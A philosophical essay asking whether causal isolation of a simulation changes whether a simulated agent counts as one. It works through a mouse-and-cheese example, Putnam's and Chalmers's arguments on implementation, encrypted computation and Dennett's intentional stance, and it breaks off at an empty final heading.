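# Does causal isolation change whether a computation counts as an agent?

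## The question, the terms and a worked case

An agent, in the loose sense that philosophy and artificial intelligence share, is a system whose behaviour is directed at outcomes. A person who crosses a room to shut a window is an agent, and most people would also count a dog chasing a ball. A computer simulation is a program that tracks an imagined world and updates it step by step according to rules. Some simulated worlds contain things that look like agents, such as traders who buy and sell imaginary shares or animals that hunt for imaginary food. A programmer can isolate such a world so that nothing passes between it and ours while the program runs. People who call a simulation like that "inert" mean, roughly, that it can do no harm outside itself. The questions are whether the thing inside is still an agent when nothing it does can reach us, and whether "inert" is the right word for the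 simulation.

### Two intuitions

Damage to the brainstem can cause locked-in syndrome, in which a person is awake but can move only their eyelids and, up and down, their eyes. Bayne, Seth and Massimini, in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), note that some patients lose even those movements, and see every reason to think that they stay conscious. It would be odd to say that such a patient stopped being an agent when she lost her last eye movement, since she still wants things and presumably still thinks about how to get them.

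Some evidence supports this beyond the oddness. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) examined 241 patients with brain injuries who did not respond to spoken commands at the bedside. The researchers asked them to do things like imagine playing tennis, and looked for a response with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, or EEG, which measures its electrical activity through the scalp. Sixty patients, or 25%, responded. The tasks take minutes of sustained effort, so a genuine response looks very much like something the patient is doing.

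It is less certain how many of the sixty were genuine. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) ran ten published EEG analyses on recordings from patients whom nobody had asked to do anything. Three of the ten still classified between 14% and 23% of the patients as positive. But the tests also produce false negatives. Bodien and colleagues found a response on the scanner or the EEG in only 38% of the patients who visibly followed commands. The intuition requires only that some of the sixty were doing what the researchers asked without visibly moving.

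Suppose a program runs for an hour on a machine in a locked room, with no network connection, and the machine then deletes the result unread. An agent is something that acts, and this program acted on nothing outside the machine, so it may seem to have done nothing at all. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed the definitions of "agent" that computer scientists were then using. One of these, by Brustoloni, requires "purposeful action in the real world", which they point out excludes all software.

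Each intuition is fairly plausible on its own, but the two are hard to reconcile. If the patient is still an agent after losing every effect on the world, it isn't obvious why having no effect on the world should disqualify the program.

### The terms

*Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of an AI textbook, describes an agent as a coupling of perception, reasoning and acting, and the environment as what the agent acts in. Together they make up a "world". The environment can be physical, as it is for a robot, or "purely computational". Franklin and Graesser make the stronger claim that a system is an agent only with respect to some environment. In their example, a robot with only visual sensors is no longer an agent, by their definition, when it is put somewhere without light, even though the robot itself has not changed.

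A *policy* is the rule by which a system turns what it has observed into actions. A thermostat's policy is to switch the heater on below 19 degrees and off otherwise. A chess player's policy is vastly longer, and nobody can write it down.

The *host* is the machine and program that carry out a simulation. A *simulated agent* is a part of the simulated world that is a candidate for agency; the name does not imply that it is an agent. The two have different inputs and outputs. A host takes in keystrokes and network traffic and outputs files and pixels, while a simulated animal takes in the sight of simulated food and outputs steps towards it. The question "is this computation an agent?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of the two is meant. Even then, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly every agent admits many plausible boundaries between itself and its environment.

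Ordinary usage doesn't settle much, because different fields use the word "agent" differently. Von Csefalvay, who models epidemics, remarks in *Between the motion and the act* (2025) that modellers have long used it for simulated people who exist only inside a computer, whereas AI developers now use it for programs that do things in our world, such as calling other software. Franklin and Graesser, like the modellers, count things that exist only inside a computer. They list artificial-life creatures, which live in a computer's memory and often run until something eats them, alongside humans, animals and robots. They exclude a payroll program, although its output reaches the real world, because that output normally doesn't affect what the program senses later, and because the program runs once and then stops until someone calls it again.

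### Kinds of isolation

*Causal isolation* means that, while a computation runs, it doesn't influence the outside world, the outside world doesn't influence it, or both. Someone always writes the program and chooses its starting values, but that influence comes before the run, so it doesn't count against isolation.

The easiest distinction to draw is between losing input, so that outside events can't affect what the system does, and losing output, so that what it does can't affect outside events. A system can lose one and keep the other. The patients who responded only on the scanner or the EEG had taken in the commands but showed no visible response at the bedside, so for that task they had input but no ordinary output, though the scanner then gave them an unusual one. Bayne and colleagues cite dreaming, the anaesthetic ketamine at certain doses, and severe cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome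 as examples of losing both. Guillain–Barré is an inflammation of the nerves that can paralyse a patient completely while blocking much of sensation.

Isolation can also be temporary or permanent. Most of the human cases are temporary, and we know about them largely because patients recovered and described them. Some Guillain–Barré patients, for example, recalled having been vividly conscious while paralysed. Permanent cases are harder to interpret. Surgeons treat some severe epilepsies in children by disconnecting a damaged part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, and leaving it in the skull with its blood supply intact. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, studied EEG recordings from ten such children while they were awake. The disconnected cortex showed slow waves like those of deep sleep, which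 the researchers take as provisional evidence that awareness there is absent or reduced.

So a mind cut off for good may not carry on as before. It would be rash to apply this to computers, though, because the operation also severs the cortex from the deeper structures that normally keep it awake, and unplugging a host's network cable removes nothing like that. All of these studies are also about consciousness, which may or may not accompany agency.

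The distinction that causes the most trouble is whose isolation is meant. Hofstadter (1981), in *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, has three students argue about a simulated hurricane, an example they borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Chris says that it is obviously no hurricane, since the machine room stays dry and no wind tears up the computer's memory. Sandy replies that a detailed enough simulation could include people on the ground who get drenched, and tells Chris, "You're just confusing levels." The third student, Pat, sees only a shadow in the machine with no storm to cast it, and Sandy eventually admits that calling the simulation a hurricane is "pretty silly". Whether or not it is a hurricane, the reports that the machine room is dry and that the simulated town is under water don't contradict each other, because they are about different places.

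Isolation can also describe either the host or the simulated agent. A host is isolated when nothing passes between it and our world, and a simulated agent is isolated when nothing passes between it and the rest of its simulated world, for instance because the program has walled it in. Either can happen without the other. Most of the confusion about sealed simulations comes from failing to distinguish the two, usually in a sentence like "it can't affect anything". That may be true of the host, but it is false of a simulated animal that has just eaten the simulated food, at least as a description of the simulated world. People also make the opposite mistake when they see how much is going on inside the simulation and conclude that some of it must be able to get out.

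This also explains some of the awkwardness about the locked-in patient. She has lost her connection to the world she lives in, while a simulated animal on a sealed host is still connected to the only world it was ever in. Her case is therefore closer to the walled-in simulated agent than to the sealed host, and conclusions about her don't carry over to the sealed host without further argument.

### The mouse, the ice and the cheese

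A small example makes it possible to hold everything else fixed while the isolation changes. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use one to illustrate their proposal, which is roughly that an agent would change its policy if what it did had different effects. Three squares lie in a row and a mouse starts in the middle. It goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it chose to go with probability 0.75 and slides to the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square with probability 0.1. The mouse scores 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. ("Chooses" is a convenience. In a simulation, a line of code sets a variable to left or right.)

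A mouse that goes right can get the cheese in two ways. It can keep its footing and find the cheese on the right, or slip and find it on the left:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

A mouse that goes left needs either to keep its footing and find the cheese in the unlikely place, or to slip into the likely one:

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.3

Going right is better by 0.4. In general, the advantage of going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), where p is the chance that the mouse keeps its footing and q is the chance that the cheese is on the right. Here that is 0.5 × 0.8. If q drops to 0.1, the advantage becomes −0.4 and the mouse should go left. It should also go left if q stays the same but the ice is so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. If both change, going right is better again.

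It also shows what isolation inside the simulated world would look like. If p is exactly 0.5, the mouse's choice has no influence on where it ends up, and its chance of cheese is 0.5 whatever it does. The mouse then has no output in its own world, even if the host is online and a thousand people are watching. By contrast, disconnecting the host from the network leaves p at 0.75, and the choice between left and right still moves the chance of cheese from 0.3 to 0.7.

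The mouse sees neither the cheese nor the ice before it moves, so its policy in any one round is "right", "left" or some mixture of the two. That policy can be learned or fixed. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that the mouse repeats the same situation many times and can adapt to what happened in earlier rounds. This learning mouse keeps a tally of how often it got the cheese on each side, and settles on the better side. A fixed mouse has a single line of code that sends it right every time. Once the learning mouse has settled, both get the cheese in about 700 rounds out of 1,000, so nobody could tell them apart by their scores.

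Suppose now that the same program, with the same mouse, runs in three ways:

| Run | What can get in after the start | What gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Connected run | An operator can move the cheese or change the ice | The operator sees each move as it happens |
| Read-out run | Nothing | Someone reads the result at the end |
| Sealed run | Nothing | Nothing; the host erases the record unread |

The sealed run is an idealisation, since a real computer draws current and gives off heat. The read-out run is much closer to ordinary practice, because hardly anyone runs a simulation and then discards the result.

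Programs like this usually get their "chance" events from a seed, a starting number that fixes the whole sequence of slips and cheese positions in advance. If all three runs use the same seed and the operator of the connected run doesn't intervene, the simulated world goes through exactly the same states in each. The runs differ only in what input could have reached them and what happens to the result afterwards. Any reason for calling the mouse an agent in one run but not in another must come from those differences.

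We first specify what we are judging (the mouse, the host, or the two together) and which variables describe it. We can then apply the various definitions of agency and see which ones classify the three runs differently. We leave the claim that the simulation is inert until last, because it is about harm, and a flood can do harm without being an agent.

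## Fixing the boundary and deciding which computation is running

Anyone testing the simulated mouse for agency first has to decide which part of the program is the mouse. They also have to be right that the machine is running a mouse at all, because an engineer who opened it would find only voltages. People tend to make both judgments without mentioning them, and causally isolating the machine makes both harder to check.

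### Where the mouse ends

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* adapts four conditions for agency from a definition by Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. The paper argues that checking any of these conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. The four choices make up a *frame*: where the boundary runs, which variables describe causes and effects, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

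The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing with it, the stick can be part of them or part of their surroundings. Software gives us even more freedom in where we place the boundary. If a learning program passes its observations through a neural network, we can draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers.

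Where we draw the boundary affects how well the mouse is doing. So far the ice has been part of the world. Suppose instead that the mouse has clumsy feet, so that the slip happens inside the boundary. The code is the same, but the mouse's output is now the square it lands in, and its policy is "right with probability 0.75, left with probability 0.25". The best policy would now be to land on the right every time, which gets the cheese with probability 0.9. The mouse still gets it with probability 0.7, which was the best it could do on ice but is rather bad compared with 0.9.

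Whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on whether its boundary includes the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater suddenly starts cooling the room. The thermostat would carry on as before, so by their definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

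The second commitment, the choice of variables, can change which goal we attribute to an agent. We need an account of what causes what to say that a bird is the source of its wingbeats but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Kenton and colleagues, who look for agents in causal models, acknowledge that their answer is relative to "a choice of variables that appear in our causal model". If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, it records only the mouse's choice and where the mouse ends up. As long as the cheese is usually on the right, the mouse will go right on ordinary ice and left on ice that usually reverses its steps. Someone who had only those two variables would conclude that the mouse wants to be in the right-hand square, when it goes there only to get the cheese.

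The choice of variables can also change the number of agents. Many learning programs have two parts, a critic that estimates how much reward each action would bring and an actor that uses those estimates to choose actions. With separate variables for the two parts, Kenton and colleagues find two agents with different aims. The actor aims to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic aims to make its ratings match the actual reward. With coarser variables, they find a single agent. They also discuss a reasonable-looking third diagram in which the critic is an agent and the actor is just machinery, but this diagram wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

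Goals are even harder to identify, because anything with an output fits some goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* mentions a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees and so "wants" 20 degrees, and a rock whose goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. Formally, a reward function that assigns zero to everything is consistent with any behaviour, since no action is worse than another. A mouse that always goes right might be after cheese or the right-hand square, or it might be indifferent to everything. Watching it for longer won't help us choose between these explanations unless somebody changes its situation or adds a principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

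Whether a system adapts also depends on how we describe it. The learning mouse changes its behavior over the first few rounds, so it adapts. But the code that compares its two tallies stays the same, so we can also describe the mouse as following one fixed rule throughout.

An *inner frame* describes things in the variables of the simulated world, such as squares, ice, cheese and the choice of left or right. An *outer frame* uses the variables of the world around the host, such as keystrokes, files, network traffic and heat. Since the simulated world goes through the same states in all three runs, unplugging the host changes none of the four commitments in the inner frame. The runs look very different in the outer frame, but those differences are in the host.

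### A closed world and the things in it

Even if the mouse can be an agent in a sealed run, the simulated world as a whole, with the mouse, the ice and the cheese inside it, is not an agent under the working definition in Biehl (2018), *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*. Under that definition, an agent perceives, acts and pursues goals, and is a "distinguished entity contained within a strictly larger system". Biehl specifies that the larger system must exist throughout the agent's presence, not just before or after, so the agent can't be everything that exists for any length of time.

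Perceiving and acting both require something to cross a boundary, and a system with nothing outside it has no boundary to cross. In the inner frame, the world of the three squares is everything there is, so it can't be an agent, but the mouse can be, because it has the ice and the cheese around it. In the outer frame, the host has a room around it, but during the sealed run it exchanges nothing with the room except some heat, so it fails the requirements of perception and action.

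In his own research, Biehl assumes that a closed system can contain agents. His thesis is a search for agents inside small formal universes, a class that includes the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to one fixed rule. Nothing enters most of these universes from outside, and Biehl's main question is what would make some patterns in them agents and others not.

It also offers a way of drawing boundaries that relies less on anyone's purposes. A pattern spread over space and time counts as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. Half a living organism is very rare, so finding one half makes the other likely. The pattern has to extend through time because entities move. A glider, a small shape that travels across the Game of Life, is made of different cells a few steps later, and if we pick out shapes one moment at a time, we can't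 tell which glider is which after two collide. A simulated mouse may also occupy different squares from one step to the next.

Biehl acknowledges the proposal's limits. Soap bubbles pass its test for entities, so passing the test isn't enough to make something an agent. The thesis doesn't define goal-directedness, and the calculation isn't feasible for large systems without heavy approximation. Still, the proposal suggests that some boundaries follow the structure of the system more closely than others, regardless of the observer.

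### Relative, but how arbitrary?

The natural objection to frames is that people can choose whichever one gives the verdict they want. They can pick the outer frame, where there is only a computer giving off heat, to conclude that a simulation contains no agents, or the inner frame to conclude that it is full of them. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* is open to this objection because it calls the choice of frame arbitrary.

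Part of the complaint confuses depending on a frame of reference with being a matter of taste. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train moves at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and perhaps 200 relative to the track, but once the frame is fixed, there is a right answer. The two people who disagree about the simulation are talking about different objects, as with the dry machine room and the flooded town.

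That deals reasonably well with boundaries, but less well with goals and adaptation. For those, the frame sets how much we require of an object, not which object we are talking about. Two people may agree on every fact about the mouse's behaviour and still disagree about whether following one fixed rule counts as adapting. The paper suggests that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, an idea it takes from Dennett, but it leaves open which principles for choosing are defensible. It also describes its argument as purely philosophical, with the formal definition and proof still to come.

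Still, the actor and critic case shows that a choice of variables can be wrong, because the third diagram leads to a false claim about what the system will try to influence. So the choice seems to me about as objective as most scientific categories. The narrower point that matters for isolation is that, whatever standard we set for goals and adaptation, the mouse meets it in all three runs or in none, as long as we judge it by what it does in the inner frame.

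### The rock that runs every program

All of this assumes there is an inner frame to use. The host contains electrical charges, and somebody has decided that one of them stands for cheese. In an appendix to a 1988 book, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that such decisions are far too easy to make.

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. A simple one alternates between two states, so over seven minutes it goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. From 12:00 to 12:07, a rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, if only because outside radiation keeps disturbing it. We can call its condition during the first minute s1, during the second s2, and so on up to s7. If we define "a" as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7,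 and "b" as being in s2, s4 or s6, then the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. By this standard, it has run the automaton.

The argument also works with more than two states. With its seed fixed, the sealed mouse program also goes through one definite series of states, and the same trick matches that series to the rock. If running the mouse program is enough for an agent to exist, then the rock contains one, along with every other agent that any program could contain.

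Chalmers replies that the rock matches only one run of the automaton. To implement an automaton, a system must be such that it *would* go on to state b if it were in state a, however it got there. A slight change in the weather might have sent the rock into a different state. The automaton may also have states that didn't come up in this run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them. The rock reproduces a record of the automaton's behaviour, just as a videotape of someone's life would go through the right sequence of images without being a person.

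He then points out that this reply isn't enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a series of different states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays where someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we can match the clock's readings to the states of the actual run. If some of the automaton's states are left over, we repeat the matching with the dial at 2, starting from one of those states, and continue with new dial settings until none remain. Every transition is now reliable, including the ones that never happened. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input.

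Chalmers concludes that automata of this kind are too simple to describe anything interesting. They only pass through a sequence of states that eventually repeats. Adding inputs helps, since the next state then depends on what comes in, but a system can meet this condition just by keeping a list of all its inputs. So he proposes the combinatorial-state automaton, whose states consist of separate parts. For the mouse, one part would hold the position of the cheese, another the mouse's choice, and two more the tallies for left and right. Each part has to correspond to its own region of the physical system, and any combination of values has to lead to the right next combination.

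The rock has no region that holds the cheese's position and that we could change without changing the tallies. A system could fake this structure only if each of its parts recorded the state of every other part at every step. With three parts, it would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger than at the start. Chalmers admits that such systems are still counterexamples in principle and would like an extra condition to exclude them. He also worries that requiring separate regions is too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory. Later work has continued to revise the conditions. For instance, Schiller proposes a further restriction in *The Swapping Constraint* on which physical states can implement a computation.

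### Whether sealing the host makes this worse

At first sight, isolation seems to matter because it removes one of the things that tied the computation to a single description. Putnam conceded that his argument doesn't carry over directly to automata with inputs and outputs, because those have to be physical events of the right sort, which a rock lacks. The connected run has a keyboard and a screen. The sealed run has neither, so taken as a whole it is the kind of inputless machine that a clock and a dial can imitate.

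Chalmers considers a person who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed, who seems to be a counterexample to the idea that a mind needs inputs. One of his answers is to move the boundary inward. If something stimulated her visual cortex, her state would change in the appropriate way, even if nothing ever does. His other answer is that her brain has the right internal parts, depending on one another in the right way, and that this is enough without any input or output. The second answer fits the sealed host well, because isolation leaves the dependence among its parts in place. If the charge that stands for the cheese were different, the score would be different, then the tallies, and eventually the mouse's choice.

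The mouse also has inputs even when the host has none, because it gets the results of earlier rounds from its own world. The clock and the dial are a problem for the program only if we describe it without separating its parts, which nobody asking about the mouse does.

Suppose a second sealed host plays back a recording of the first, charge by charge. Both go through the same states and erase everything at the end. On Chalmers's account, only the first runs the mouse program, because changing the cheese halfway through the recording would not affect any later state.

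Some people doubt that so much can depend on things that don't happen. Chalmers mentions an argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who imagines blocking a connection in a part of the system that is currently idle. The actual sequence of events stays the same, so it would be strange if this switched off someone's experience. The objection has force for consciousness, which we think of as going on at a particular moment, but I think it has less for agency. If the learning mouse was going right anyway and we delete the instructions that would have taken it left, we turn it into the fixed mouse, and we can sensibly say that it has lost an ability it wasn't using.

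Not everybody accepts that there is a fact about which computation is running. Schweizer defends the simple view that Putnam's argument exploits, on which implementing a computation is never an intrinsic property of a physical system and always depends on an observer's ascription. If that is right, the mouse exists only under somebody's description. But the programmer can go home, leave the sealed host running and still describe what is in it as a mouse, because describing something doesn't require contact with it. So even on this view, isolation doesn't decide whether there is a mouse.

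### One gate, two readings

Chalmers's conditions stop a rock from running every computation, but they don't guarantee that a machine runs only one. Shagrir shows this in *Computation, implementation, cognition* with an electronic component that has two inputs and one output. If both inputs are above 5 volts, the output is between 5 and 10 volts. If both are below 2.5, the output is below 2.5. Otherwise, the output is between 2.5 and 5.

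Logic circuits treat voltages as zeros and ones, so we need a threshold. The choice of threshold decides what the component computes:

| Inputs | Output | If "1" means above 5 volts | If "1" means above 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 V and 1 V | below 2.5 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| 1 V and 8 V | 2.5 to 5 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 3 V and 3 V | 2.5 to 5 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
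| 8 V and 8 V | 5 to 10 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

The component is an AND gate under the higher threshold, where the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and an OR gate under the lower threshold, where the output is 1 when at least one input is. Both descriptions are reliable and cover every case that might come up. Shagrir credits the philosopher Mark Sprevak with a simpler version that needs only an ordinary gate with two voltage levels. If we swap the names "0" and "1", AND becomes OR.

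We can't choose a new threshold for each gate, because the output of one is the input of the next. That restricts the possible readings but doesn't reduce them to one. With a suitable mixture of components, Shagrir builds a chain that computes four ANDs in a row under one threshold, and AND, OR, AND, OR under another. The same method could be used to build a large machine that runs two different programs of the same size at once. Shagrir thinks this counts against the idea that running the right program is enough for having a mind. Chalmers had already accepted that one lump of matter might support two minds, and he suggests attributing mental properties to a system together with a particular computation. That seems a sensible policy for agency anyway. We should ask whether the mouse program that the box is running is an agent or contains one, rather than whether the thing in the box is an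 agent.

The mouse's goal can be reinterpreted in a similar way. One bit in the host records the square where the mouse ended up, and another records the square with the cheese. A gate compares them and outputs 1 if they match, and the learning mouse comes to favour the side that has produced more 1s. We can also read the second bit the other way round, so that the value that used to mean "cheese on the right" means "cheese on the left". The voltages are unchanged, but the gate now outputs 1 when the mouse and the cheese are in different squares. Under this reading, the mouse avoids cheese and succeeds about 70% of the time.

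In the connected run, the screen settles which reading to use, at least for practical purposes. It shows a yellow wedge in one of the squares, and the operator who clicks to move the wedge will not accept that it marks the place without cheese. In the read-out run, the printed result partly settles the reading. The sealed run has only the names that the programmer gave to the variables, and those make no difference to what the machine does.

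So isolation does remove the reason for calling the mouse's goal "cheese" rather than "no cheese". I think this is a smaller loss than it sounds, because on either reading the mouse ends up favouring whichever side more often makes the gate output 1, and would switch sides if the ice or the odds changed. Relabelling changes the name of the goal, but not whether the mouse has one or which physical state the goal is.

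### Looking for one program inside another

With the mouse, we know where to look, because somebody wrote the program and can tell us which variable is which. Working out whether an enormous computation contains an agent is much harder, and requires a general account of when one program contains another.

*When Does One Program Embed Another?* (2016) looks for a way to tell whether one program contains another. Computer science's standard way of comparing problems considers only inputs and outputs, but the essay observes that a program might take no input, produce no output and still simulate another program inside it, which fairly describes the sealed run.

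The essay first tries matching bits. Program B contains program A if a computable rule maps each moment and memory location in A to a moment and location in B that always holds the same bit. This fails for much the same reason as Putnam's rock, because the rule can itself compute what A would do and then point to any convenient 0 or 1 in B. The essay's remedy is also close to Chalmers's. It requires that if we flip a bit in A and the corresponding bit in B, everything that follows must still correspond. A further refinement lets a bit in A correspond to a complicated pattern in B. This is necessary if, for example, B simulates a world's physics and A runs on a computer built inside that world.

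Two counterexamples remain. One is a program called the "causality soup", which works through every possible logical expression in order of complexity and reuses its earlier results. By this definition it contains every program, which seems too generous. The other program contains a faithful copy of A and a tripwire that stops everything if the history ever looks abnormal. It seems obvious that A is running, but the definition excludes it because any interference sets off the tripwire. *Monk Treehouse* (2018) illustrates the second problem more vividly with an order of monks who calculate by moving stone weights around a huge treehouse. The weights are so heavy that the building would topple if one were out of place. The monks are certainly computing something, yet the answer to almost any question of the form "what if this stone were over there?" is that the treehouse would fall down.

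The tripwire matters for sealed simulations because a cautious programmer might well install one. A host that wipes itself at the first sign of tampering would fail a strict test based on interference, even if it had been running the mouse.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, makes a more ambitious proposal as part of a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism. It starts with a complete hypothesis about the universe and derives from it which programs are running. Roughly, a program is running if the physical facts would have been different had its output been different. A second step determines whether a running program is an agent and, if so, what its goals are. Kosoy treats whether two agents can affect each other as a separate question. She imagines that one of them acts at random and measures how much the other could learn about those actions from its observations.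 An agent that nobody can learn anything about is still a running program. Much of the mathematics remains to be done, but separating these questions seems right, and people who say that a sealed program "isn't really doing anything" usually treat them as one question.

### The encrypted mouse

This separation is harder to maintain for one kind of isolation. Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Anyone with the key can read the results, but to everyone else the computer seems to be turning random strings into other random strings. Aaronson's *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* describes a thought experiment by Andy Drucker in which someone encrypts a simulation of your brain this way and hides the only copy of the key in another galaxy. The question is whether the computation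 is still producing your consciousness.

Jessica Taylor's *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025) argues in small steps that a simulated mind is probably still conscious when it is encrypted and the key is destroyed. If an ordinary simulation can be conscious, then so can an encrypted one with the key next to it, because encryption only adds another layer between the program and the hardware. Moving the key a centimetre away shouldn't matter, nor should the next centimetre, and so on up to a light-year. Destroying the key at that distance shouldn't matter either, since otherwise a mind would depend on a distant event that makes no difference to anything near it. One reader suggested replacing consciousness in the argument with a simulated robot's knowledge of its surroundings, and the mouse would work just as well as the robot.

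An encrypted mouse passes the test of interference. A typical scheme includes a public key, which can encrypt but not decrypt, and we could use it to insert an encrypted "cheese on the left" in round after round. The results would be unintelligible to us, but anyone who later decrypted the record would find that the mouse had drifted left. The mouse's choices still depend on its tallies, and its tallies still depend on the cheese. The rule that identifies the mouse's behavior in the random-looking strings is the decryption procedure, which is complicated but computable.

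But complicated rules of interpretation are also what let a rock count as running a computation. Taylor mentions a second way to exclude rocks, allowing only interpretations that are computationally realistic. The encrypted mouse also meets that standard while the key exists. Once the key is gone, nobody can carry out the interpretation in a reasonable amount of time, so on a strict version of the rule the mouse no longer counts as running. The two solutions to Putnam's problem therefore agree about rocks and ordinary sealed hosts but disagree about an encrypted mouse whose key is gone.

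Taylor's argument about distance is meant to show that the mouse can't vanish like that. I find it more persuasive for consciousness than for agency. A woman becomes a widow the moment her husband dies on another continent, even if nothing changes where she is. "Counts as running the mouse program" might be a status of that kind, but an experience doesn't seem to be. Another reader of the essay made the good counterpoint that the physical state of the air and light fixes how a rainbow looks, even if nobody could efficiently work that out from a list of particles. The difficulty only reflects the limits of the person trying to work it out. Taylor replies that it isn't clear the rainbow is that hard to compute, and that the same principles will have to cover both cases.

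A related story shows that this sort of isolation has little to do with what happens inside the computation. Aaronson credits it to the physicist Daniel Gottesman in *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*. Alice has some encrypted emails and no key to decrypt them. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the upload with the public key, and has it read the emails inside the encryption, where they are plain text to her. She presumably now knows what they say, but she can't bring the answer out without breaking the code, which would take an impossibly long time. She can get out by running the whole computation backwards, but then she forgets what she read. Aaronson comments that no new physics is involved, and that everything depends on which physical systems count as instantiating Alice.

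The same encrypted computation can be described in an inner frame, where Alice reads her mail and the mouse looks for cheese, or in an outer frame, where there are only random strings. If any frame that fits is acceptable, the inner frame remains acceptable after the key is lost. If we should prefer frames that help someone predict what will happen, the inner frame loses its advantage when the last copy of the key is destroyed. An ordinary sealed run is different, because anyone who could look inside would find the mouse as predictable as before.

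## Testing with the intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) makes predictability the test of whether something has beliefs and desires. If he is right, we can ask whether treating the mouse as an agent helps predict what it does, and whether sealing the host changes the answer.

### Three ways to predict

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The *physical stance* works from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. This always succeeds in principle but is usually far too laborious. The *design stance* ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will do what its designer meant it to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. (If somebody has pumped the clock full of liquid helium, it's time to go back to physics.)

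When we take the *intentional stance*, we ignore the design as well. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. As a rule, we assume that it believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. The predictions are often rough. For a chess player, we might narrow a long list of legal moves to half a dozen sensible ones.

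Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them. By this standard a lectern doesn't qualify, because treating it as a believer gives us no predictive power that we didn't have before. We could predict that it won't move by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit.

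That reply seems to make belief depend on how much the observer knows. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this problem by imagining Martians so good at physics that they can predict every human movement from the particles. Dennett answers with the example of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 General Motors shares. The Martians can predict each movement of the broker's fingers, but they miss a real pattern if they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. We can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

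*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* would set a higher standard, the "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many cues, and no single chemical mechanism covers just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food therefore unifies them in a way that physiology can't. A single mechanism covers everything a thermostat does, so saying that it wants something adds nothing. The mouse would also fail this test, since a comparison of two tallies explains every move it makes, but it would fail in all three runs.

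### What a thermostat's beliefs are about

Dennett is willing to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Strictly speaking, even these beliefs attribute too much to it, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With different attachments, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. By itself, the mechanism can only believe that some A is too F or too G, and that doing K would make A more F.

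We could then improve the device's connections to the world. We could give it an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it's probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It could also learn to buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device more complicated inside and leaves fewer other jobs that it could do. Once we can't think of any other environment in which it would work, Dennett is happy to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

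This suggests that connections to the world matter, but a sealed computation may contain connections of the relevant kind. The simple thermostat's belief is about a particular boiler because the thermostat is attached to that boiler, and the mouse is still connected to its simulated cheese when the host is offline.

This attachment is admittedly weak. The same two tallies would work just as well in a program that chose between two supermarket queues, so the mouse has, at best, beliefs like a thermostat's. The attachment is weak because the mouse is so simple, and connecting the host to a network wouldn't strengthen it.

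### A chess player in a closed world

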